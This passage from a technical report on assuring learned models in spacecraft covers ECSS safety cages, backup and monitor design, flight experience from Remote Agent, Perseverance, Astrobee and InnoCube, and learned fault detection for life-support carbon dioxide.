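Takeovers can also interfere with the mission. In another experiment, the filter often intervened to keep an inspection network within its speed limits. The spacecraft used less fuel but no longer inspected every point on its target.

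### Building a safety cage from a list of failures

The ECSS safety cage is broader than Simplex and can also include hardware and human checks. ECSS recommends starting with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail and how each failure affects the system. The analysis treats the model as a black box, so engineers can begin it before training the model. The first column of the table below follows ECSS's list of failure modes, and the other two apply it to the docking network.

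| Failure mode | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | No range estimate arrives | A timer that triggers a switch to the laser |
| Function performed wrongly | The network reports 60 metres when the true range is 40 | Comparison with the laser |
| Wrong timing | A correct estimate arrives two seconds late | A limit on the age of each image |
| Too much or too little data | Half of an image is missing | A check on image size |
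| Incorrect input value | Glare hides the port | A check for unfamiliar images, and the laser |
| Value out of range | The network reports −3 metres | A rule that rejects impossible ranges |
| Wrong data type | The guidance software misreads the number's format | An interface test before flight |

Most of these failures are familiar from conventional software, and simple checks will catch them. The hardest to catch is a plausible wrong answer, such as 60 metres instead of 40. The table can list this failure, but not which images would cause it or how often.

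ECSS advises considering a way to intervene for each failure that could have critical or catastrophic consequences. An intervention can block a change or force one. It can use fixed rules, voting between several methods, or physical devices such as a switch that cuts off excessive current. Engineers can also check the model's output against an independent source of information. If a model chooses the angle of the solar panels, for example, temperature sensors can show roughly which side of the spacecraft faces the sun.

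ECSS illustrates the process with a model that estimates a lander's height above the Moon so that its engines fire at the right time. Firing too late would probably destroy the lander, while firing too early wastes fuel but should be survivable if there is enough in reserve. ECSS proposes comparing the model's estimate with one from a conventional algorithm. If the two disagree, a referee program chooses between them, partly by checking whether the incoming data resemble the training data. Close to the surface, the referee gives priority to the conventional algorithm, which is less precise but more robust.

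This makes sense for safety, but it gives the model the least influence where its extra precision might be most useful. The conventional method's accuracy also limits what the comparison can detect. If that method can be wrong by 5%, the cage must tolerate differences of at least 5%, so it cannot guarantee the 1% accuracy that may have been the reason for using a learned model.

In ECSS's second space example, a model estimates range from images during a rendezvous, where a collision would be catastrophic. A Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the spacecraft's motion with new measurements, sets upper and lower bounds on the range. If the model's estimate falls outside these bounds, the spacecraft can switch to its other sensors or move away.

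ECSS generally advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second learned model adds failure modes and may share the first one's weaknesses. Conventional software and hardware are also easier to qualify. ECSS does not follow this advice strictly, since its Moon example allows a second learned model that uses a camera. The advice is soundest when the second model would be the only protection against a dangerous failure. A second model that can only raise an extra alarm does less harm if it is wrong.

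### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

ECSS's building blocks also include a distribution check, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest version rejects any measurement outside the range in the training data, but it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. A better check measures how far an input x is from the training average μ, taking account of how the measurements normally vary together:

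D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair is related. Suppose cabin humidity and carbon dioxide usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2. If carbon dioxide is two standard deviations above average and humidity is two below, D is almost 9, even though each reading alone is equally unusual in both cases. The second combination might indicate a broken sensor.

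This check works well when the input is a few measured quantities, but not when it is a camera image, because individual pixels indicate little about whether a scene is familiar. Engineers usually have to summarise the image with a neural network first, so the check also depends on machine learning. If the summary leaves out the reflection that confuses the docking network, the check will miss it.

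A model's own confidence is not a safe substitute. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, and that its confidence score shares all of its blind spots. Even the conformal method that Chenni and colleagues calibrated on translated images failed to flag 2.9% of the photographs. False alarms also occur, because an image can look unusual without affecting the range estimate. A distribution check is therefore useful for deciding when to rely less on the model, but it should not be a project's only defence against a catastrophic error.

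### Moving the strictest work to the backup

Suppose a wrong range estimate from the docking network could kill the crew. The table shows how the European rules would classify the network and its backup, assuming each backup qualifies as a compensating provision.

| Protection | Network's category | Category of the backup's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | No backup |
| Conventional software | B | A |
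| Hardware only | B | No software to classify |
| An operating procedure | B | A for any software the procedure depends on |
| Two conventional software backups | B | A for both |

A second backup can make the spacecraft safer, but it does not lower the network's category further. If the worst outcome were the loss of an uncrewed lander, the same reasoning would put the network in category C and its software backup in category B.

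The main argument for this approach is that it moves the strictest verification to software that engineers can check. For example, full MC/DC is useful for testing a short program that compares speed with a limit. A reviewer can read the formula, trace it to a requirement and test it on both sides of the limit. Engineers can also try to prove that the backup always keeps the spacecraft safe.

Besides that formula, the category A work includes any software that measures position, decides when to switch or controls the thrusters after a takeover. The amount of work depends on what the backup has to do. A backup that only moves the spacecraft away from the station can be fairly simple. If the backup has to complete the docking, the project must build a second docking system to the highest standard, and may then have little reason to use the network.

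Aviation is more cautious. In conventional aircraft design, developers can sometimes build one part of a system to a lower level if an independent part also protects against the failure. EASA's *Concept Paper* of 2024 does not allow this reduction inside an ML constituent, so a developer cannot justify a lower level for the docking network by adding a monitor within the same constituent. An applicant could argue that a separate laser system lies outside the constituent and should count when EASA sets the level for the constituent as a whole. On a strict reading of the rule, the network keeps the level of its function even with the laser system.

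EASA presents its guidance as a first set of objectives, and it probably adopted the rule for the same reasons as its ceiling, which were limited experience and unproven methods. A reduction also depends on the model and the monitor failing independently, which is hard to show if both use the same processed images. EASA lists safety risk mitigation separately from AI assurance, which suggests that it wants a monitor to supplement evidence about the model rather than replace it.

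The quality of the model matters even with a good monitor. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error in one approach out of 100​0, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors. If the misses are independent, a dangerous error gets through in one approach out of 100,000. If less thorough development raises the network's error rate to one in 100, the combined rate rises to one in 10,000. A project that uses the European credit to do less work on the model should therefore check that the backup is good enough to make up for the reduction.

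The European approach seems better for functions that have a simple, separate backup, because a laser that can stop the spacecraft's approach gives more protection than extra documentation for a neural network. EASA's rule makes more sense when the monitor shares the model's inputs or when nobody has measured how many errors the monitor misses.

### Four conditions for a backup to work

A monitor can only respond to errors it can detect. In the rendezvous example, suppose the Kalman filter accepts estimates within half a metre of its prediction and uses them to update that prediction. A sudden error of 5 metres would trigger an alarm. But if a changing reflection makes the error grow by 1 centimetre per image, the filter may keep accepting the estimates, and after 500 images the spacecraft could be 5 metres from its estimated position. Checking the estimates against an independent laser would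 avoid this.

The backup also needs enough time to work. Suppose a lander can slow its descent at 3 m/s² after overcoming gravity. If the monitor discovers a height error when the lander is really 100 metres up and falling at 40 m/s, the backup needs about 270 metres to stop, so even a perfect braking program cannot prevent a crash. Engineers have to set the monitor's limit to allow time for detection, switching and engine start as well as braking.

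There must also be a safe state that the backup can reach. A spacecraft near a station can often back away. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it could also enter an elliptical path around its target, which it can follow without thrust in a simplified model of orbital motion. Both maneuvers use fuel, so whether the spacecraft is in the safe region depends partly on how much fuel it has left. A lander with too little fuel either to land or to return to orbit has no safe state it can reach, even if its monitor detects the problem immediately.

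The main system and its backup must not fail for the same reason. When the guidance software on the first Ariane 5 failed, the rocket's standby unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the nuclear industry's dominant concern about shared failures is faults common to identical copies of software, and its main defence is to use different designs. Even two different programs can fail together if they use the same dirty camera, and several lasers of the same type could fail together in the dust near the lunar surface. For category B, ECSS suggests limiting the power, memory and data connections shared by the model and its cage, and preventing the model's failures from spreading to the cage.

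### False takeovers and unsafe transitions

A monitor that acts too readily can also be dangerous. Suppose it checks the docking network once a second and wrongly takes over in one check out of 10,000. An hour-long approach involves 3,600 checks, so if these are independent, the chance of at least one false takeover is about 30%. If the network makes a dangerous error only once in 1,000 approaches, about 300 approaches will have a false takeover for each one with a real error. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false takeovers but delay a necessary one by two seconds.

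The acceptable balance depends on the consequences of a takeover. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door, which can safely reopen for no reason, with Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS indicated that a single unnecessary climb would probably make pilots switch it off. Its developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They also designed it to wait until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted.

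A false alarm from a monitor may cause a spacecraft to use fuel it needs for a later emergency or miss its only chance to land. The hazard analysis should therefore cover unnecessary takeovers by the backup system as well as missed ones.

Switching to a backup carries its own risk. ECSS warns that a spacecraft may pass through other unsafe states on its way from danger to safety. For example, suppose the network reports a range of 52 metres and the backup reports 48. If guidance software calculates speed from successive ranges 0.1 seconds apart, it will calculate an approach speed of 40 m/s at the switch and may fire the thrusters violently. Engineers can avoid this by giving the backup its own speed estimate from the start. They should also test takeovers from many positions and speeds, because a backup that works well from a standstill may not work during a turn.

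Returning control to the model as soon as the spacecraft is back inside the limit can also cause trouble, because the model may immediately push it out again and control will switch back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues note that this rapid switching can wear out equipment. One remedy is to require a clear margin before the model regains control, for instance a speed 10% below the limit. Another is to keep the backup in control until it finishes its manoeuvre or a person approves the change.

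### A person as the backup

ECSS includes human approval or a veto among its building blocks, for example by a person who checks a rocket's computer-generated mission plan before launch. The conditions for an effective backup are easy to meet here because this person has time to read the plan, can compare it with other information and can simply refuse to approve it.

They are much harder to meet in an emergency. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and ordered him three times to recover, but the student could not respond and the instructor had no way to fly the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

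Controllers on Earth cannot stop a bad landing on Mars, because a message and its reply can take from about six minutes to more than 40. An astronaut on a docking spacecraft may have tens of seconds to intervene, but only if the display doesn't get its range from the network being monitored. If the screen shows 60 metres when the station is 40 metres away, even an attentive astronaut may have no reason to act. People also tend to pay less attention to systems that rarely fail, so a procedure that works in a planned test may work less well after six months without a failure.

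A project team that wants to lower a model's category because of a human backup should test how often crew members notice failures and recover in time. The failures should be unexpected, and the test should use the real displays and delays. If the crew can turn off an automatic monitor, the test should cover that too, because the monitor provides no protection while it is off. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could turn it off.

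## What flights with AI on board have shown

In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in charge of parts of its Deep Space 1 probe, including the ion engine, the camera and the pointing system. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, explains that operators gave the program goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and it worked out the individual commands. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could switch the program off.

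Remote Agent planned using descriptions of the spacecraft's parts and their behaviour that its developers had written, rather than a model learned from training examples. It searched these descriptions for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. Success with this kind of planner is therefore no evidence that a neural network will give a sensible answer to an unfamiliar image. The flight is still relevant to verification because a fault that testing had missed appeared within a day.

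### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Bernard and colleagues could not test every situation in which Remote Agent might have to act. They ran more than 300 tests on fast, simple simulators for each of six software releases, but managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test rigs. The program might have needed a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in its two-day experiment. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These tests revealed two new bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

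Engineers could choose these 88 tests because they could read the planner's description of the spacecraft. A neural network's parameters give engineers no comparable guide to where its behaviour changes.

Fixing bugs became harder as the flight approached, because every code change required repeating tests that the team no longer had time to run. A review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes. The team often left a bug in place and restricted the flight plan to avoid triggering it.

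Remote Agent took control at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. At 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The spacecraft was healthy, so controllers collected diagnostic data before halting the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily. By then, Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives.

The cause was a deadlock, in which two parts of the program running at the same time were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This could happen only with very precise and unlikely timing.

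*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error of the same form two years earlier. In 1997 they used a model checker, a program that tries every order in which the parallel parts of software can run. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of Remote Agent's code to a 500-line model, then about a week checking it, and found five errors. One was in a routine that checks for new events and pauses if there are none. The routine would miss an event that arrived between the check and the pause.

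Havelund and colleagues recommended a lock to prevent interruption between the two steps. The code that failed in flight was in a different part of the program and lacked the same kind of lock. Searching the rest of the program for the same pattern might have found the error, but the formal analysis was only a feasibility study, and the team relied on conventional testing to qualify the software for flight.

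The testing never triggered the deadlock, even in more than 300 hours of system-level runs. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs would limit the chance of failure to about 1 in 1,000 per run, but only if the runs resembled the flight. According to Havelund and colleagues, nobody had anticipated the conditions that caused the deadlock.

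The developers quickly wrote a fix, but mission managers decided not to upload it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, Remote Agent ran its original code in a new six-hour experiment on 21 May. This time a sensor reading never reached the program, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

The experiment met 100% of its objectives but had two faults in about 35 hours, one of which stopped the program. Both faults concerned how conventional software exchanges information, so they could also occur in the code around a neural network.

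### Rovers and a language model

NASA's Mars rovers have used hand-written autonomy for much longer. AEGIS, a program NASA introduced on Opportunity and later installed on Curiosity, finds rocks in camera images by their outlines and ranks them by properties scientists have chosen. The rover can then point an instrument at the best match without waiting for instructions from Earth. A poor choice mainly wastes an observation. Errors in Perseverance's driving software can be more serious, because it builds a height map of the ground ahead and compares possible paths across it. Years of use have given these programs a service history, but that history does not cover learned models that might replace them.

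In December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned with a machine learning model. Engineers used Claude, an Anthropic model that processes images and text, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. According to Tech Briefs, the model received orbital photographs and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions.

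The model did this work on Earth and never controlled the rover directly. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) includes an animation, made from the rover's data, that shows the rover continuing to compare paths during the drive. Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* gives the drive distances as 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

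The 500,000 figure is the number of quantities engineers checked, not the number of routes they tested. Two successful drives are far too few to measure reliability, since a method that failed on three routes out of four would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 16. Engineers may also have improved the routes. *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that they made minor edits, while *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an account by the model's developer, Anthropic, describes the commands as written by Claude. A better measure of the model would be the share of its proposed routes that engineers had to correct or reject, including routes that were never sent to Mars.

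### Screening images in orbit

ESA's Phi-sat satellites are a clearer case of learned models working on board. Phi-sat-1, launched in 2020, carried a neural network that identified cloudy images of the Earth so the satellite did not have to send them to the ground. Phi-sat-2 followed in 2024 with several applications, including cloud and ship detection.

A mistake in image screening can lose a picture or waste time on the radio link, but it doesn't harm the satellite. Image screening is therefore a sensible first use for a learned model, though it provides little evidence about models that control a spacecraft's movement. It could still produce a large service record, because a satellite takes many more pictures than a lander makes landings.

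That record could be misleading if the satellite deletes every image the network rejects. Scientists would see any cloudy images the network let through, but never the clear ones it rejected by mistake. To measure both kinds of error, operators need to send down a random sample of the rejected images too.

### A learned first guess on the space station

Some learned models have now helped control movement. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 centimetres wide, that flies inside the International Space Station. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) reports that a neural network helped plan Astrobee's movements on 13 February 2025.

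Astrobee's planner must find a path that uses little thrust, stays within speed limits and avoids obstacles. A conventional program, called a solver, starts from a rough guess, usually a straight line, and improves it step by step. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 solved examples to supply a better starting guess, but left the solver to enforce the safety limits.

The researchers tested the software in simulation and on a robot floating over a flat table before using it in space. In a four-hour session on the station, Astrobee flew 18 trajectories. Operators on the ground were ready to take over, and all the obstacles were virtual. The results table gives the average effort needed to find a path.

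| Movement | Solver steps from a straight line | Solver steps from the network's guess | Time from a straight line | Time from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 2,096 | 2,357 | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 634 | 254 | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The network was most useful for rotations and familiar obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, most of its guesses broke the planner's rules, for example by going straight through the obstacle. This supports the design because the network failed in a predictable way and the solver, a conventional program, corrected its guesses, adding about 1.5 seconds.

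The network's guess still affected the solver's final paths. Banerjee and colleagues describe the final paths as the same from either starting guess, but on average, those that started from the network's guess needed about 12% more control effort than the others with unfamiliar obstacles and about 32% less with familiar ones. A problem like this can have several acceptable solutions, and the starting guess can affect which one the solver finds. Engineers should therefore check the solver's limits as carefully as they would if the network's output went straight to the thrusters.

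The tests also exposed problems outside the network. Astrobee finds its position by recognising visual features inside the station, and its estimates drifted in areas with few of them. The team chose areas with more features, reduced rotation and added a way to abort a movement. The time available for planning varied with processor load, so the team made the solver's step limit adjustable.

### Attitude control on InnoCube

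A neural network had more direct control on the German satellite InnoCube, which weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal reaction wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the network, entirely in simulation, to command the wheels. In *LeLaR*, they describe it as the first AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit.

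The team built a safety cage following the ECSS handbook, starting with an analysis of how the controller could fail. They were mainly concerned that a faulty controller could spin the satellite fast enough to strain its flexible antennas and disrupt communication. The cage limited the wheels' speed and acceleration, and a separate monitor would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. The satellite's solar panels generate enough power while it tumbles, so it would be safe without active control.

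The network first took control on 30 October 2025. It brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on each axis after 114 seconds and kept it there for more than four and a half minutes. The researchers then retrained the network to respect the turning limit and tested the new version in December. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes. The table compares two series of manoeuvres with simulations and with the satellite's conventional controller.

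| Series | Network reached 1° | Conventional controller reached 1° | Network's average time in orbit | Network's average time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven manoeuvres, mostly repeats of one turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 66 s | 34 s |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 87 s | 50 s |

The comparison with the conventional controller is biased in the network's favor. InnoCube's original mission never required pointing more accurate than 17 degrees, so its engineers had little reason to tune the controller for 1 degree. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the conventional controller's results as a reference, not as a test of which controller is better.

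In orbit, the network reached its target every time but took nearly twice as long as in simulation. The wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after engineers switched them on, failed to respond to commands at low speed or gave false speed readings. The training simulations included none of this behaviour. The network's success is encouraging evidence that it could cope with moderate differences from its training, but the delay would matter for a spacecraft that had to turn before a fixed deadline, such as an engine burn.

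The satellite had no star tracker to measure its direction accurately, so the researchers estimated each turn from gyroscope readings. The 1-degree figure therefore measures how well the network followed that estimate, not how accurately the satellite pointed at a fixed star.

No experiment triggered the safety cage. This is a good sign for the network, but it means the flights did not test whether the cage can take over from it. The team could test this by deliberately running a poor controller on InnoCube, since the satellite can survive a period of tumbling.

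### What developers reported in 2019

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of autonomous systems in several industries for *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*. Of the 41 who answered the question on certification, 24% said their system had gone through it. Individual flights do not show how common certification is.

The survey appeared in 2025, but the researchers collected the answers between April and June 2019, before most guidance on machine learning existed. The answers therefore reflect earlier practice, and the researchers are repeating the survey to see what has changed.

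Even for 2019, the figure is very uncertain. It represents about ten of the 41 respondents. With a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie between 14% and 39%. This sample was not random, because the researchers invited contacts, mailing lists and paper authors, who could then pass the survey on. People with successful projects may have been more willing to reply, and those working on secret or commercial systems may have been less able to.

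Respondents also meant different things by certification. They named NASA standards, a guide to computer security and internal company standards, which do not require the same evidence. About 40% of the people who named their industry worked in space, and only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning. The survey therefore supports the claim that some developers had taken autonomous systems through some form of certification by 2019, but it cannot give a certification rate for learned models on spacecraft.

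### What service history can add

Under DO-178C, developers can offer service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives. They must show that the earlier use is relevant to the new one, that they controlled changes to the software and reliably recorded its problems, and that the software ran for long enough. Developers relying on the flights in this section would have trouble meeting these conditions for any use more demanding than those already flown.

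Software changes are a particular problem for learned models because results for one version do not carry over to a retrained one. InnoCube's October flight used a different version of the network from the December flights, so even its short record covers two models.

Whether a flight record is relevant to a new system depends on the conditions of use as well as the software. Astrobee's network was used with virtual obstacles in one part of the space station, and InnoCube's was used for short turns within strict speed limits. Neither record would apply to a docking camera, even if the inference code were the same. The earlier flights could help show that the code runs reliably on a particular computer, but not that a new set of parameters is safe.

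Published flights could look more successful than the work as a whole. Researchers have more reason to publish a successful first flight than a failed one, and companies may keep failures confidential. Some projects also stop before they produce a flight result. Djebko and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to use a learned attitude controller on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, which ended with simulations and ground tests of the full system. Remote Agent is a good model for reporting because its developers described both faults in detail, even though they could claim to have met every objective.

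A clean flight record may be partly due to the protections around the model. On Perseverance, engineers checked the routes and the rover had its own driving software. On Astrobee, the solver repaired bad guesses. These records support using a learned model with the same protections, but not removing them. A project that wants evidence about the model alone has to record what the model proposed before anything corrected it.

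There is little flight experience in any case. InnoCube's two series contain 13 successful manoeuvres. Even if these were independent and representative, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 20%. Many more flights could lower that limit for a function that runs often and can fail without serious harm, but they would build confidence in a crewed landing much more slowly.

Service history is more useful for finding mistakes in the other evidence. The flights revealed slow reaction wheels on InnoCube and poor position estimates on Astrobee, and engineers can add both to their simulations and hazard analyses. Engineers can also use flight data to check whether a simulator predicts real performance. InnoCube's simulator predicted the final pointing error but not the time each turn took. A project can get these benefits from a short, well-protected flight if it keeps the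 raw data and reports what went wrong.

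## The evidence needed for life support, navigation and experiments

The criticality category of the cabin model, the docking network or the data classifier depends on what the model controls and what else is on board. To choose a category, engineers identify the worst failure that could realistically happen, then work out how long it would take to do harm and whether a backup could act in that time.

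### How quickly carbon dioxide builds up

If the air-cleaning equipment stops, the level of carbon dioxide rises at a rate that depends on the crew's breathing and the size of the cabin. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), a technical brief on crew health, gives one astronaut's output as 1.04 kilograms a day with exercise and 0.91 without. At 1 kilogram each, four people produce 0.167 kilograms an hour, which is about 3.8 moles of gas. In a cabin of 100 cubic metres at 22 °C (295 kelvin), the ideal gas law gives the hourly rise in pressure:

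ΔP = nRT/V = 3.8 × 8.31 × 295 / 100 ≈ 93 pascals, or 0.7 mmHg

Here n is the number of moles, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. For comparison, air pressure at sea level is about 760 mmHg.

NASA limits the average carbon dioxide level in a cabin over any hour to 3 mmHg. It previously accepted levels from 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg. The table shows how long a cabin that starts at 2 mmHg would take to reach each of four levels.

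| Carbon dioxide | Significance | Time after removal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 mmHg | Lowest level at which astronauts have typically reported headaches | 1.1 hours |
| 3 mmHg, averaged over an hour | NASA's limit | 1.9 hours |
| 4.5 mmHg | Reports of fatigue and nausea above this level | 3.6 hours |
| 14.9 mmHg | Level on Apollo 13 before the crew adapted their filters | 18 hours |

These times assume average breathing. Ewert, Downs and Keener (2021), in *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions*, explain that the figure of 1.04 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day represents an 82-kilogram astronaut who exercises for 30 minutes a day. Crews on missions longer than a month exercise more and produce more carbon dioxide. An astronaut breathes out 0.46 grams a minute asleep, 0.72 awake and 4.99 during hard exercise. When one of four people exercises hard while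 the others are awake and at rest, the crew produces about two and a half times as much as when all four are awake and at rest. A model trained on too little exercise data could therefore mistake exercise for a breakdown, or the reverse.

Cabin size matters just as much. In a capsule of 10 cubic metres, the same crew would pass 4.5 mmHg in about 20 minutes and reach the Apollo 13 level in under two hours.

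The calculation also assumes that fans mix the air. Moddemann, Steude and colleagues point out in *Automated Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis of the Environmental Control System* that cabin air does not circulate by itself in weightlessness, so a ventilation failure can keep carbon dioxide and smoke from reaching the detectors. If the fan stopped in a closed sleeping compartment of 1 cubic metre, the sleeper would raise the carbon dioxide level inside by more than 11 mmHg an hour, while a sensor elsewhere in the cabin might register nothing unusual. Even a perfect forecast from that sensor's data would not help, so deciding where to put the sensors is part of validating the model.

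### Advising the crew or running the equipment

Suppose the cabin model only forecasts carbon dioxide, and a conventional alarm sounds when the level reaches the limit. NASA requires such an alarm both on board and on the ground. If the model misses a breakdown, the crew get less advance warning but still hear the alarm.

False warnings may do more harm. The space station's backup for removing carbon dioxide is a supply of single-use lithium hydroxide canisters. A crew that opened one after every false warning could run short and have to go home early. That would be major mission degradation, which puts the model in category C. Requiring the crew to check the measured level before opening a canister could serve as a compensating provision and lower the model to category D.

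This low category depends on the alarm staying separate from the model. If a project removes the alarm because the model seems to do the same job, a missed breakdown could kill a sleeping crew, and the model moves to category A. The canisters would not lower it to B, because nobody would know to open them. The model would also need a higher category if the crew could silence the alarm because of its forecast.

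A model that controls life-support equipment can cause an emergency. The station's American carbon dioxide removal system has two sets of absorbent beds. While one set cleans the air, the system heats the other and opens it to space to release the gas it has collected. A model that chose only when to swap the beds could let carbon dioxide build up over hours. A model that moved each valve separately might open a path from the cabin to space, which would leave the crew much less time to respond. A mechanical interlock could prevent that, and there is little reason to let a learned model control individual valves.

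With the interlock in place, the worst credible failure is a slow build-up of carbon dioxide that kills the crew, so the controller starts in category A. A separate carbon dioxide sensor could operate a relay that returns the equipment to a fixed cycle, which would lower the model to category B. The crew would still need the alarm and the canisters as a third protection, because the model and the relay could both fail, and the European safety standard does not allow any two independent failures to have catastrophic consequences.

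The crew can be a good backup here if the alarm sounds early. NASA cites recent ground studies in which carbon dioxide at normal spacecraft levels did not impair thinking. After Soyuz 23 landed in a lake in 1976, however, its crew had to close the ventilation, and rescuers found them alive but incapacitated by the gas. A procedure that relies on the crew therefore has to start hours before the level becomes dangerous, and a small capsule may not allow that much time.

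### Learned fault detection in life-support systems

Researchers have tried learned and statistical fault detectors on data from life-support and related systems, mostly by replaying old records on the ground.

In *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection in Safety-critical Systems* (2024), Iino, Nomoto and colleagues studied a cooling loop in the station's Japanese module, where a pump failed on 26 March 2012. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the temperature of the pump's power electronics from readings such as cabin temperature and humidity. A large difference between the predicted and measured temperatures triggered an alert.

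Two projects trained autoencoders on data from Columbus, the station's European module. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings, so a poor reconstruction suggests a fault. ESA's *ORBIT-STAR* (2024) describes a test that Airbus ran on the ground with five telemetry channels. Moddemann and colleagues used two years of data from the module's life-support system, which produces more than 1,000 signals every second.

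In *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (2024), Rewicki, Gawlikowski and colleagues looked for anomalies in an Antarctic research greenhouse built to develop ways of growing food on long space missions. They used two statistical methods whose workings people can inspect.

| Study | Data | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iino and colleagues | Five months, one pump failure | None of one | 2 in 680 hours |
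| ESA | 25 anomalies and rare events over ten years | Some stuck sensors; no rate | "Relatively low"; no rate |
| Moddemann and colleagues | Two years for training, with a list of known anomalies for checking | Many very short anomalies; no rate | No rate |
| Rewicki and colleagues | 97 sensor variables during 2020 | Unknown, because nobody had labelled the faults | Unknown, for the same reason |

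The only rates in the table are for the cooling loop. Alerts rose from 2 in 680 hours to 128 in 595 hours during the weeks before the pump failed. The first signs appeared two to three weeks before the failure, which would have given controllers time to prepare a repair. However, Iino and colleagues chose their model and alert threshold after comparing options on this failure, so the result is not an independent test. Even in an independent test, detecting the only failure would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 95%.

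If 1,000 signals each had a detector that raised two false alerts in 680 hours, controllers would receive about three false alerts an hour, even though one detector's rate of about one a fortnight seems tolerable. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) warns that with so much telemetry, even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm operators. Making a detector stricter can cause it to miss nearly all anomalies. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, 84% of one network's alarms were correct, but it found only about 1% of the anomalies.

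The Columbus detectors missed anomalies that lasted only a few seconds. That is probably acceptable for carbon dioxide, which takes more than an hour to reach the limit, but not for a fire or an air leak. Their trouble with stuck sensors is more worrying. ESA found that the network could overlook a sensor frozen at one value if its twin gave a similar reading. When the two readings differed, the network tended to flag both sensors, leaving the crew to work out which to trust. A conventional rule that raises an alarm when a reading has not changed for an hour would catch the frozen sensor, and a third sensor would show which of the two differing readings was right.

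Real faults are too rare to train these models well. *Generating Anomalous Regenerable CO2 Removal System Data* describes this shortage for carbon dioxide removal and reports faults produced in a laboratory instead. In *A Diagnostics Model for Detecting Leak Severity*, Nabity, Mohany and colleagues (2022) introduced a leak into a removal bed and trained a model to diagnose it. This is a good way to obtain labelled faults, but engineers can only create the faults they think of, and they might never think of the broken fan in the sleeping compartment.

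Research is now moving from detecting faults to responding to them, as in *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues, 2026). A model that responds to faults has more authority than one that only detects them. According to *Space AI* (2025), learned recovery strategies are acceptable in operation only with verification, safe fallbacks and clear limits on the model's authority.

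None of these studies would justify letting a learned model control a crew's air. They better support using a model only to give advice. Such a model has an advantage over a camera network because its forecasts can be checked automatically against later sensor readings. If it predicts the carbon dioxide level an hour ahead, comparing the prediction with the sensor reading an hour later gives the error. A project can therefore collect thousands of checked forecasts during ordinary operation, although few will involve a breakdown.

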